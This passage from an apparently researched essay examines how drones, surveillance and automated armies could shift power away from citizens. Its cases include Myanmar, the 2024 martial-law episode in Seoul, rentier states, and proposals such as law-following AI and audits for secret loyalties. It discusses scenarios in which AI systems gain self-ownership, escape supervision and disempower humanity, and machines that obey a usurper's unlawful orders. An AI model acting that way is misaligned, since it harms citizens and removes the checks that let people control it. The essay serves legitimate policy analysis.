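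At the generals' request, China also restricted exports of drones and parts. An expert interviewed by ACLED said a farm drone that cost about $3,000 in 2023 cost $6,250 by 2025. At those prices, $100,000 would buy about 33 drones in 2023 but only 16 in 2025. Rebels have looked for suppliers outside China and bought parts instead of whole drones. A village blacksmith could once repair a musket, but nobody in Myanmar can make the drones' motors and chips, so farm drones meet Orwell's standard of a cheap, simple weapon only while their makers are willing to sell them.

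The security writer Bruce Schneier saw a similar pattern on the internet. In *The Quick vs. the Strong*, he argues that people without power use new technology more efficiently, but the powerful have more power to apply once they adopt it. In Myanmar, the rebels had roughly a three-year lead.

Myanmar's army has retaken 22 of the 101 towns it lost, though only 9 per cent of the lost territory, according to Al Jazeera's *Air raids, conscripts and China*. Rebels had taken months to capture Kyaukme, on the main road to China, but the army retook it within three weeks in October 2025, Dhaka Tribune's *Myanmar junta regains territory with heavy air strikes, backed by China* (2025) reports. In April 2026 rebels left Falam, near the Indian border, after a six-month assault, and told Al Jazeera that they had run out of bullets.

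Drones were again only one cause of this recovery. ACLED counted 1,134 airstrikes in the first five months of 2025, up from 197 in the same months of 2023. China pressed two of the three ethnic armies into ceasefires. Above all, the army began conscription in 2024, and by mid-2025 it had sent more than 70,000 conscripts into its offensives. The Star's *Human‑wave attacks and drones* (2025) describes how the army combined conscripts with drones. The generals therefore came to depend more on people even as they bought more machines, and Arnold doubts that drones can ever replace the troops the army needs to hold the countryside.

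The rebels are still adapting. On 10 September 2026 they sent six drones against the Tada-U air base, which shares a runway with Mandalay's international airport. State media said the defences stopped all six without damage, but AGC Communication News' *MYANMAR. La Giunta perde la superiorità aerea* reports that the airport was still closed two days later. In November the army was using its own attack drones in Karen State after heavy infantry losses and Thai complaints about stray shells, according to resistance officials cited in Karen News' *Myanmar Junta Deploys FPV Suicide Drones South of Myawaddy Following Frontline Losses* (2026).

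An automated defence can fail suddenly, but a ruler with reserves can recover. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to disable cameras and remotely operated guns along the Gaza fence, and thousands of attackers crossed it. Israel had relied on those machines and had relatively few soldiers nearby. Hamas could not hold what it overran, and Israel called up hundreds of thousands of reservists for the war that followed. The Syrian rebels who overthrew Assad in 2024 also had attack drones, but they won so quickly mainly because his soldiers left their posts.

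These cases suggest that cheap drones can help start and sustain a revolt, but favour the government once it has adapted and secured a foreign supplier. Autonomous drones could help either side. A drone that needs no control link is immune to the jammers that set back Myanmar's rebels, and the rebels could copy its software for free. The government could copy it too, and would no longer have to find pilots or conscripts.

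### Stopping protest before it grows

A ruler would rather prevent a revolt than fight one. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a crowd can grow from one person. A hundred people may all be angry but differ in how many others must be protesting before they join. One will start alone, one will join when one other person is protesting, one when two are, and so on up to 99. Each person who joins brings out the next, until all hundred are protesting. But if the police arrest the second person at home that morning, the third sees only one protester and stays away, and so does everyone else, though they are as angry as before.

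Surveillance helps the police identify whom to arrest. It also deters others, because people who know that a camera will identify them wait for a larger crowd before they join a protest. Until recently this took a very large staff. East Germany's Stasi had about 90,000 full-time employees and roughly twice as many informers for a population of 16 million. Software that recognises faces and reads messages could do much of their work, which would leave fewer people who might leak secrets or lose faith in the regime.

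Some governments already have such software. Arnold writes that Chinese firms have supplied Myanmar's generals with facial recognition and tools for intercepting data and tracking people's locations. ACLED reports that the army also used drones to watch the crowds in 2021 when it first killed unarmed protesters. In China, the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues found in 2023 that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later protests.

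Surveillance has failed too. The Stasi knew a lot about the people who marched in Leipzig in 1989, but the party's leaders would not order anyone to shoot them. Iran's government watches its people closely, but protests still spread across the country within days of the currency's collapse. A shock like that makes many people willing to protest at once, so police can't stop them by arresting the first few before others join. Surveillance is probably best at stopping protests that grow slowly from a few activists or one workplace, which is how a strike usually has to begin.

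For now, police officers still have to arrest the protesters whom cameras identify. An officer who warns a friend or loses a file gives protesters some protection, which they would lose if machines did the officers' work too.

### Where the violence would go

Rebels who destroy a ruler's machines cost him money but kill none of his people. In *Blood and robots* (2019), the political scientist Erik Gartzke starts from the idea that most wars end when one side would rather give in than suffer any more. The owner of a robot army can replace what he loses, so destroying it will seldom persuade him to stop. The weaker side must either submit or attack something he values more, and Gartzke expects it to turn to his leaders, logistics, allies and finally civilians. Gartzke cites Somalia, where President Clinton decided to withdraw after a warlord's forces killed 18 Americans.

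The stronger side has a similar problem. If it destroys all the enemy's robots and the enemy still refuses to submit, it cannot win unless it is prepared to hurt people. Gartzke compares this to the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Britain and the United States had built heavy bombers partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches. But the bombers could rarely hit military targets, and the two countries ended up killing enormous numbers of civilians.

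Gartzke mostly has foreign wars in mind, and his argument changes when a ruler faces his own people. Clinton had to care about American deaths because he answered to American voters. A ruler who needed nobody might not care how many civilians the rebels killed, in which case attacking civilians would achieve nothing. The political scientist Max Abrahms found in 2006 that groups that mainly attacked civilians almost never got what they demanded, even from governments that did care.

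Rebels could still attack the ruler himself or the few people who run his machines. In April 2024, rebels in Myanmar attacked a base while the army's second-in-command, Soe Win, was visiting, and Arnold cites a report that one attempt on a general's life severely injured him. He was a commander in an army of hundreds of thousands, and the war went on. Threatening an automated army's technicians could backfire. They are the people who could most easily stop the machines, but a technician who fears that rebels will kill him needs the ruler's protection and is less likely to refuse the ruler's orders.

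On the government's side, Myanmar gives only limited support to Gartzke's prediction. ACLED attributes at least 191 deaths to the army's drone strikes, and at least 158 of the dead were civilians, but the count overstates the civilian share because it excludes strikes during battles. The army also did not need drones to start killing civilians. The Straits Times' *Myanmar military strikes central heartland to crush resistance* reports that in November 2026 the United Nations' top court found Myanmar's security forces responsible for genocide against the Rohingya minority in 2017.

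Gartzke thinks that European empires ended partly because occupying a country takes so many people, and bombers and submarines are "pretty poor at crowd control". Cheap ground robots could patrol a hostile country for much less, and a ruler could also use them at home. Gartzke calls his conclusions about democracy highly speculative, but the shortage of people to occupy the countryside is the main reason Myanmar's army has recovered so little of the land it lost. If machines could hold villages, the army's opponents would lose their best remaining advantage.

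### What resisters would have left

Foreign governments could still help or harm a revolt. China at first supported the October 2023 rebel offensive in Myanmar because it was angry about criminal gangs on the border. It later cut off the ethnic armies' ammunition and pressed them to stop fighting, according to the Associated Press article *Myanmar army shifts to offense as resistance weakens in bloody civil war* (2026). Rebels who rely on a foreign sponsor are vulnerable if the sponsor's interests change.

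The generals need foreigners as well. Their jets have flown on illicit Iranian fuel, and Russian technicians maintain some of the aircraft. An embargo on fuel and parts would work like a factory strike by people abroad, whom the army couldn't arrest. But enough governments would have to take part, and Michaels, in *War to nowhere*, thinks they are unlikely to do much to cut off the army's fuel, money or industrial supplies.

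Rebels sometimes control something that the wider world needs. In October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel group in Myanmar, captured a mining area on the Chinese border. The mining belts there produce roughly half of the world's heavy rare earths, according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar military steps up fight for rare earth area and border routes*. Robots' motors use magnets that contain these metals, so the rebels control part of the supply chain for automated forces. They have not gained much from this so far. China found other sources within Myanmar, and in 2026 Myanmar's military launched an offensive to retake the mines.

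Full automation would weaken this kind of leverage only if the ruler's own territory supplied everything he needed, and no country today is that self-sufficient. Automation could also make foreign governments more willing to intervene, because they could send robots where they would not risk soldiers. Some would help the rebels, while others would help the ruler, as Saudi Arabia did in 2011 when it sent troops to support Bahrain's king.

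Many rulers have been brought down by quarrels within their own regimes, including several whose armies had fired on protesters. Protest helps cause these quarrels, since a crowd that the police can't disperse is evidence that the leader has lost control, and his rivals can use it against him. They may also want the crowd's help. If machines could disperse any crowd, a protest would no longer be evidence that the leader was weak, and the protesters would have little to offer a rival who had machines of his own.

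Rulers also try to look legitimate, even when they rely on force. Myanmar's generals held a tightly controlled election that ended in January 2026, and in April their commander, Min Aung Hlaing, became president and invited the rebels to peace talks. He may have wanted foreign recognition more than his people's consent, but a government that needs conscripts and taxes also gains if fewer people hate it. With full automation, he would have to worry only about the opinion of foreign governments and of the few people who still passed on his orders. Their opinion could still matter a great deal, as the guards' opinion did for Hume's sultan.

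Legitimacy would matter again when the ruler died. Someone else would have to command the machines, and heirs who disagreed about who that should be might look for allies. One of them could promise the public a vote or an income in return for its support, but he would have little reason to keep the promise once the machines obeyed him.

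## What would rulers do with people they no longer needed?

An heir who broke that promise would still have to decide what to do with the people he made it to. He could pay them an income anyway, ignore them, fence them out or kill them. Machines would make all of these possible, but his choice would depend on what he wanted and feared.

Nazi Germany's murder of disabled people is probably the closest modern case of rulers killing people because they were of no use. Propaganda had presented patients in institutions as a waste of money, and officials wanted the hospital beds for the war. By August 1941 doctors had gassed about 70,000 patients. That month Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, condemned the killings in a sermon and warned that badly wounded soldiers could be next. Joseph Goebbels thought the regime would lose Westphalia's support for the war if it punished him.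 Three weeks after the sermon, Hitler stopped the gassings, but doctors went on killing patients with drugs and starvation. Historians disagree about how much the protests mattered, because the programme had roughly reached its target. Any protection the patients did get came from people whose sons and labour the regime still needed.

### Exterminism

The American writer Peter Frase described the darkest possibility in *Four Futures*, a 2011 essay for the socialist magazine Jacobin that he expanded into a book in 2016. He assumes that machines do all the work. What happens next depends on whether energy and materials are plentiful and whether people are equal:

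| | Equality | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty | Communism | Rentism |
| Scarcity | Socialism | Exterminism |

Frase borrows the word "exterminism" from the historian E. P. Thompson to describe a future in which an elite no longer needs workers and there isn't enough for everyone to live as the rich do. The elite fears that the poor will take its property. It can buy them off with welfare, but Frase thinks this encourages further demands. It can retreat behind walls, as in Smith's essay, but the crowd outside remains a danger. The last option is "the genocidal war of the rich against the poor".

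Every step in this sequence depends on fear. A ruler whose machines could hold off any crowd would have little to fear from the poor, so he would have less reason to kill them, even though killing them would then be easiest. The more dangerous period may come earlier, when the machines can attack a crowd but the rich still doubt that they can keep one out.

Scarcity is a separate motive. Settlers and governments killed or drove out many of the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia because they wanted the land, and often kept doing so after those peoples were no longer a military threat. A ruler might similarly want the water or farmland that unneeded people were using.

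Neglect is more likely than killing, since it requires no orders. Commonweal's review of Frase's book says that he thinks systematic killing could follow if food or water ran short in a very unequal society, and treats "malign neglect" as virtually guaranteed. Oxfam's *Book Review* notes that he also quotes a 1983 article by the economist Wassily Leontief, who compared workers to horses after the arrival of the engine. The United States had more than 20 million horses around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. The number fell because owners bred fewer horses once keeping idle ones made little sense, not because anyone set out to exterminate them. The comparison is incomplete because many people, unlike horses, own property, vote or have relatives in the government.

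Frase's rentism gives another reason to keep people alive. Even with plenty for everyone, the rich might enjoy having power over others. He points out that hedge fund managers who earn a billion dollars in a year keep trying to earn more, though they could never spend it all on themselves, and suggests that the rich might employ human servants as a status symbol. Such rulers would keep people alive mostly to display their status to them.

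### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect that even rulers who have no wish to harm anyone would neglect people they no longer needed. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people produce taxes and profits and can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. A state builds schools because educated workers pay more tax, and a technology company offers free meals because its engineers could leave. Once AI does the work, they argue, this spending no longer brings a return.

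They use teaching as an example of why human jobs might disappear even where people prefer humans. Most parents would still want a human teacher, but the government would have no financial reason to fund the school. Countries that live off natural resources offer some precedent. Carnegie Endowment (2000) describes how moderate education brings little reward in these economies, while governments may spend some of their resource income on popular programmes that do nothing for productivity.

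The argument is better at explaining why schools might close than why pensions would stop. Governments in rich countries spend around 8 per cent of national income on public pensions, although few pensioners will ever work again. They do this partly because pensioners vote, and partly because workers expect to become pensioners. So losing economic value may not be disastrous for people as long as elections still decide who governs. Drago and Laine more or less accept this, since in The Intelligence Curse they treat democracy as probably necessary for escaping the curse and expect autocracies to succumb to it.

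### Losing control without a plan

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments could stop serving people without anyone intending it. These systems serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the systems need human labour and thought to function. In the United States, pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If machines replace that labour, most income will no longer go to workers unless someone redirects it.

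Competition drives the process. A company that requires human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. A minister who relies on AI for advice, and then for drafting laws, may end up approving laws that nobody in the ministry fully understands. Each of these choices is sensible by itself, and a company or state that refuses them falls behind. Rulers could lose control this way too, so this scenario is quite different from Frase's.

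In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments but have little say. They compare this to indigenous cultures in North America today, which produce more art than ever but have little influence over the states they live in. In the severe outcome, AI systems and the businesses they run outbid people for land and energy until some necessities become unaffordable, and humanity might die out.

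The extinction scenario needs more explanation than Kulveit and colleagues give it. A machine can outbid a family for farmland only if the law lets it hold money or if its owner wants the land. As long as machines have human owners, an economy that neglects most people reflects the choices of those few owners, who could decide otherwise. Kulveit and colleagues answer that some AI systems might effectively own themselves and that nobody could supervise work on such a scale. That might happen, but extinction would also require governments to let the problem grow unchecked for a long time.

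In their simplified model, wages rise during the early stages of automation, because people become more productive at the tasks that remain, and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers might therefore be earning more than ever shortly before they lost their leverage, and few would see a reason to strike.

### Would plenty make rulers generous?

Optimists reply that looking after people would cost almost nothing in a rich enough world, and the arithmetic supports this. The world economy now produces about $14,000 a year for each person. If it doubled every year for seven years, it would be 128 times as large, and giving everyone today's average income would take 0.8 per cent of output.

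Foreign aid gives some idea of how much people give when giving costs them little and the recipients have little power over them. In 2024 rich countries gave about 0.33 per cent of their national income, less than half the 0.7 per cent target the United Nations set in 1970. If the owners of the larger economy gave away the same share and divided it equally, everyone would get about $5,900 a year. That is several times the World Bank's threshold for extreme poverty, but for most people in rich countries it would be a terrible drop in income. Land could also become much more expensive, since robots can't make more of it.

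So even fairly stingy rulers might keep everyone alive, if the economy grew this much before people lost their incomes. The larger problem is that people who depend on charity can't make it continue. The United States closed its main aid agency in 2025, within about six months of a new president taking office, and the foreigners who relied on it had no vote. The Intelligence Curse argues more generally that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power.

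### Does oil make governments less democratic?

Rentier states, which live mainly off income from oil or other resources and hardly tax their people, are the nearest thing to a historical test. If rulers share power only because they need people's work and taxes, oil income should make them less willing to share it.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those which depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences. The effect was not confined to the Middle East, and according to *the paradox of plenty and democracy* (2012) it was strongest in poor states. Ross tested three explanations and found at least limited support for each:

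- Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people make fewer demands.
- They can afford stronger security forces.
- Growth based on oil doesn't bring the social changes, such as better education, that usually encourage democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this in 2011. They argued that comparing countries with one another is misleading, because the Gulf's ruling families were undemocratic before anyone found oil there. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil, and that some became more democratic. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that Latin America's oil-rich states had been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

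Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. They re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did harm the chances of democracy after about 1980. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent found no robust long-run effect in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, using several statistical methods and three measures of democracy.

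The safest conclusion is the narrower one that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer, which Ross (2013) calls robust in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. Joseph Wright, Erica Frantz and Barbara Geddes found in 2015 that it does so mainly by protecting dictators from rival dictators, perhaps because it pays for a larger army. There is much less evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships. The Intelligence Curse cites a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

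### Norway, Oman and the Gulf's migrant workers

When Norway found oil in 1969, it had long been a stable democracy with an honest civil service. It put the money into a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each citizen. But oil provides only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, compared with 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia, so Norway's government still needs its taxpayers. Norway shows that a democracy can survive large oil revenues, but not whether it could survive if the government no longer depended on its people.

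Dictators with similar resource incomes have treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each had kept the same ruler since that decade. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109.

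Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, expect dictators with oil to keep the money within a small circle unless they face a credible threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos of Oman faced such a threat from a communist-led rebellion in the Dhofar region that lasted until the mid-1970s. A machine army could have crushed the rebels and left him no reason to build clinics. Although he kept spending on public services for decades after the rebels' defeat, he may have feared another revolt. When people protested in 2011, he promised 50,000 new jobs.

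The Gulf states offer evidence that usefulness alone does not decide how rulers treat people. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, and they do most of the building, driving, cooking and nursing. For decades a foreign worker's right to stay depended on one employer, who could have the worker deported for complaining. Citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less, get free schooling and health care, help with housing and often a comfortable government job.

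Migrants are essential as a group, but the state can replace any one of them with another applicant from Nepal or Bangladesh. Citizens are few, many have family or tribal ties to the rulers, and the rulers can't easily deport them. If machines took over the work, the state would probably send most migrants home, but little need change for citizens. So belonging to the right group can protect people who do little work, at least while the group is small and the money lasts.

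Rulers can also take away people's citizenship. Kuwait had the Gulf's most powerful elected parliament until its emir suspended it in May 2024. Since then, with no elected body left to object, the government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti through marriage.

### Where oil is a poor guide

Oil states still need soldiers, and rulers who distrust their own people have to recruit those soldiers from abroad, as Bahrain's king does. Oil states also need customers, and these are economies that run on human labour, where workers and voters have some influence over trade and sanctions. If those economies automated too, neither the oil states nor their customers would depend on a large workforce.

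Oil also runs out, which gives a government some reason to educate people for other work. Saudi Arabia has tried to diversify its economy while giving women more freedom. The Intelligence Curse argues that AI would never run out and would keep improving, so governments would lack even this reason.

Other differences give more reason for hope. An oil state must import most of what its people use, whereas a state with robot factories could make those goods very cheaply. The countries where AI is most advanced also have larger and more varied economies than most oil states had when they found oil, and several are old democracies. Norway's experience suggests that starting with these advantages could matter a great deal.

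### Do owners need customers?

Another reason many people find the whole argument implausible is that if nobody earned a wage, there would be no one to buy what the robots make. The writer Martin Ford made this case in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* (2013), pointing out that individuals or governments ultimately buy everything an economy produces. On this view, owners would have to keep the public reasonably well off for their own sake.

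But the buyers don't have to be workers. With invented figures, an economy that produces 100 units a year could sell them like this:

| Buyer | With wages | Without wages |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60 | 0 |
| Owners | 10 | 20 |
| Companies buying machines and buildings | 20 | 60 |
| Government, mostly for arms | 10 | 20 |

In the second column, everything produced still sells. The economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky argued over a century ago that this was possible. Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes him as saying that when a machine replaces a worker, greater demand for machinery makes up for the lost demand for consumer goods. Luxemburg quotes his stronger claim that supply need never exceed demand, "however low the level of social consumption", if whoever runs production has enough information and can move resources freely. Bukharin and Luxemburg,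 both Marxists, thought he was wrong, but he was describing a centrally directed economy, which a ruler who owned the machines would have.

Owners would have to spend what they earned, on luxuries, factories or weapons. If they tried to hoard it, goods would go unsold and factories would stand idle. This could easily happen during the transition, while thousands of companies were still competing. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each company saves money by replacing workers, but the lost sales fall mostly on other companies, so together they automate more than is good for them. Owners' spending can solve the problem only if they spend at least this share of the savings in the same industry:

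λ(1 − η)w / (w − c)

Here *w* is the wage, *c* is the cost of the machine that replaces the worker, λ is the share of wages that workers spend in the industry, and η is the share of lost income that they recover elsewhere. Suppose the wage is $40,000, workers spend half of it in the industry, and they recover nothing. If the machine costs $20,000, owners must spend every dollar they save. If it costs $5,000, they must spend 57 per cent.

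*The AI Layoff Trap* concludes that owners are unlikely to spend enough. But the share they need to spend falls as machines get cheaper, and owners who buy rockets or tanks instead of groceries still keep other factories busy. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) similarly finds that owners' spending changes the size of the problem in a local economy but doesn't remove it. Wages matter so much in that model because workers spend more of their income locally than owners do. These are good reasons to expect bankrupt shops and perhaps a deep slump, but they don't show that the owners of mines, power stations and robot factories would need the public forever.

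Some people doubt that investment can replace consumption for long. *Beyond AI Taking Jobs*, which argues that an economy doesn't ultimately need human consumers, concedes that investment-led booms in the United States, the Soviet Union and China all ended. Private investors eventually want customers for what their factories make, but a ruler who wants a larger army or a colony on Mars can keep building as long as he has materials.

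Giving people money to buy things doesn't make owners as a group richer either. If the government takes $100 from the owners and gives it to people who spend it on the owners' food, the owners get their $100 back but have less food. They gain only if the food would otherwise have gone to waste.

Part of the ruling class would also lose out. Landlords in ordinary towns and the owners of supermarkets, cheap clothing brands and advertising firms all need customers with money, so they might lobby for a guaranteed income. Frase points out that each would prefer the others to pay for it. Their influence would also shrink as their sales fell. How quickly that happened would depend on two opposing forces described in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026). Machines take over more of the tasks that only people could do, which reduces what workers earn, but they also make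 people more productive at the remaining tasks.

### Would rivalry between states help?

Competition between states once helped ordinary men get the vote, because governments needed them as soldiers. The Intelligence Curse explains this with a theory from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, that states can't freely choose how to organise themselves because uncompetitive ones don't survive. Bronze was scarce, so bronze weapons favoured a small elite in chariots. Iron was common enough to arm large numbers of infantry, and power spread more widely. Machine armies could reverse that spread of power, since a state would get stronger by spending money on robots instead of people.

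*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise expects states to put their own strength first, because they can't count on help from others, and says automated labour could make them more competitive economically. Drago and Laine worry that a state which taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income would fall behind one that didn't.

How far behind depends on the form of the payment. Suppose output doubles every year in a state that reinvests everything, and grows proportionally more slowly in one that reinvests less. If every state starts with an output of 1, they end up here:

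| What the state gives its people | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 1,024 |
| Half of each year's output | 5.7 | 32 |
| A fixed amount, half of its starting output | 16.5 | 512.5 |

A state that always shares half of its output with its people keeps falling further behind its rivals. One that pays them a fixed amount stays about a year behind, because the payment becomes a tiny share of output as the economy grows. Rivalry therefore gives rulers a strong reason not to let people share fully in growth, but a fairly weak reason to let them starve. Still, a state that is a year behind has half as many drones, and a government in an arms race might not accept that. During the famine of the early 1930s, which killed millions of people, Stalin's government exported grain to pay for imported machinery.

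Rival states sometimes protect people from their own rulers. India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971 and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in late 1978 both ended mass killings, though neither country invaded mainly for that reason. If robots made such invasions easier, neighbours might intervene more often. But no country invaded Germany to save its disabled patients from being killed, or the Soviet Union to feed its starving peasants, and a country with a large robot army would be at least as hard to invade as either.

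### Votes and property without leverage

People might keep their rights even if they lost the power they used to win them. Americans and Britons kept the vote when their governments stopped conscripting soldiers. Laws, habits and courts don't disappear just because factories no longer need workers, but someone still has to enforce the laws and court rulings.

If ordinary people owned shares in the machines, they would have an income without working. Norway's sovereign wealth fund could pay every citizen about $9,000 a year at the 3 per cent return that the government treats as safe to spend. But shares are only secure if courts and police uphold them, and one person who commanded the police machines could ignore the courts. Russian aristocrats had far better claims to property than most people have today, and the Bolsheviks cancelled those claims within months of taking power.

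State payments are even easier to cancel. Kulveit and colleagues point out that taxpayers have some power over a government that depends on them, but that this reverses if the government distributes most of the wealth. It could then cut off the income of anyone who organised a protest, without sending any robots. Making the payments automatic and equal would help, as long as officials had to follow the law.

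Elections could protect people for longer than strikes or revolts could. A politician who wants office must offer voters something, even if he has no other use for them, and voters who live on state payments would have a strong reason to back whoever promised to continue the payments. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections would continue while AI systems made most of the real decisions. That would be a serious loss, but voters who could still remove a government that cut their incomes would have much more protection than Gulf migrants do.

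Elections would work only while politicians accepted defeat. If machines did the work of soldiers, civil servants and police officers and obeyed only the president, a president could lose an election and stay in office.

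## What rules could keep a machine army from serving one faction?

A president who wants to stay in office after losing an election needs his automated army to help him, or at least not to stop him. Few of the rules governments have made or discussed for military AI deal with this. Most aim to prevent weapons from killing the wrong people and to keep a human in control, but the person who approves every strike may be the one overthrowing the government.

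Suppose a general sends 500 armed drones to surround parliament and confirms every target himself. This is still a coup, even though a person controls the weapons throughout and the number of civilian deaths may be low. By contrast, a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank kills civilians but doesn't help anyone seize power.

Rules about human control can still make coups harder, even if that isn't their purpose. If a person must approve each shot and can handle only ten drones, a force of 10,000 drones needs 1,000 operators, too many for a plotter to handpick.

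### The American directive

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued it in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current version, from 2023, has a central requirement that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a provision requiring the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days.

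Because the directive is internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published one by late November. President Trump wants the new version to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", which the memorandum defines as the people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". The memorandum gives no method for deciding whether an objective is lawful when officials disagree. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of giving only lip service to constitutional rights.

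The Pentagon has been preparing for more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine from April 2026 under which future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has said that people must be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", though a usurper would want the same assurance.

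### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, its 128 member states gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

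Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules on autonomous weapons at UN talks, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and any member can block a decision (The News, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). In October, 163 states had supported a call for treaty negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, where decisions don't need consensus. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the conference a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people.

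A ban on machines that target people would also make it harder for a ruler to fire on a crowd without human operators, mainly because he would have fewer such weapons in his arsenal. The convention covers wars, including civil wars, but explicitly excludes riots and other internal disturbances, so a new protocol with the same scope would not apply to a government shooting protesters. Even if it did apply, a ruler about to overthrow his own constitution is unlikely to be deterred by a treaty.

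### Rules aimed at power

Other proposals are meant for the coup itself. Forethought recommends several of them, including law-following AI, audits and limits on how much force one person can direct. Each would make some routes to a coup harder, but somebody could remove it:

| Rule | Danger it addresses | Who could most easily remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines refuse unlawful orders | A leader whose orders come before the law | Whoever can retrain the machines |
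| Several officials share command | One official acting alone | Whoever appoints the others |
| One person directs only a small share of the force | A commander with enough machines for a coup | The head of state or the legislature |
| Several independent suppliers | One company controlling the whole army | The ministry that signs the contracts |
| Audits for secret loyalties | A hidden master | Whoever controls the auditors' access |
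| Some units remain human | All of the above, if the soldiers refuse to join | Whoever sets the military budget |

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Designers would make them refuse illegal orders and comply with a broad set of legal requirements, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Otherwise, the paper warns, government AI could be much more willing than human officials to carry out unlawful orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that governments should verify that AI agents obey the law before giving them any power.

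The proposal extends an old principle about human employees. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that anyone who acts for someone else must still obey the law, whatever his employer wants. An employer therefore cannot simply hire people to break the law for him, but he could get around the principle by using machines that had no such duty.

The law is harder to apply to machines than to people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on a person's intent, which does not transfer easily to AI. It also warns that some actions are harmless when a person does them but not when AI does them at great speed or scale. In a coup, one robot might be ordered to close a bridge and another to guard a television station. Either order could be lawful in an emergency, and neither robot would need to be given information about the other.

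A ruler can also change the law before giving orders. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament's consent. The police had already arrested many Communist members, and stormtroopers surrounded the building during the vote. A robot built to obey the law would have had to determine whether the act was valid before it could determine which later orders to obey.

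### One order in Seoul

On the evening of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, claiming that the opposition was paralysing the state and threatening the constitutional order. A military decree banned political activity, including parliament's. Soldiers broke into parliament through the windows. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the legislators out. Yoon denied it, but the Constitutional Court found that he had given the order. The soldiers did not carry it out, and at about one in the morning 190 of the 300 legislators voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it before dawn, and the court removed him from office the following April.

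If robots had received the same order, the outcome would have depended on their design:

| How the robots treat the order | Likely result |
|---|---|
| They obey the president | They remove the legislators, and nobody can vote |
| They judge whether it is lawful | They probably refuse, and parliament votes |
| They do nothing if the law is unclear | Parliament votes, unless other forces remove its members |
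| They wait for a court to decide | Parliament votes long before the court rules |

The second design works well here because South Korea's constitution clearly requires a president to end martial law if a majority of all legislators demand it. He therefore can't lawfully remove legislators to prevent the vote.

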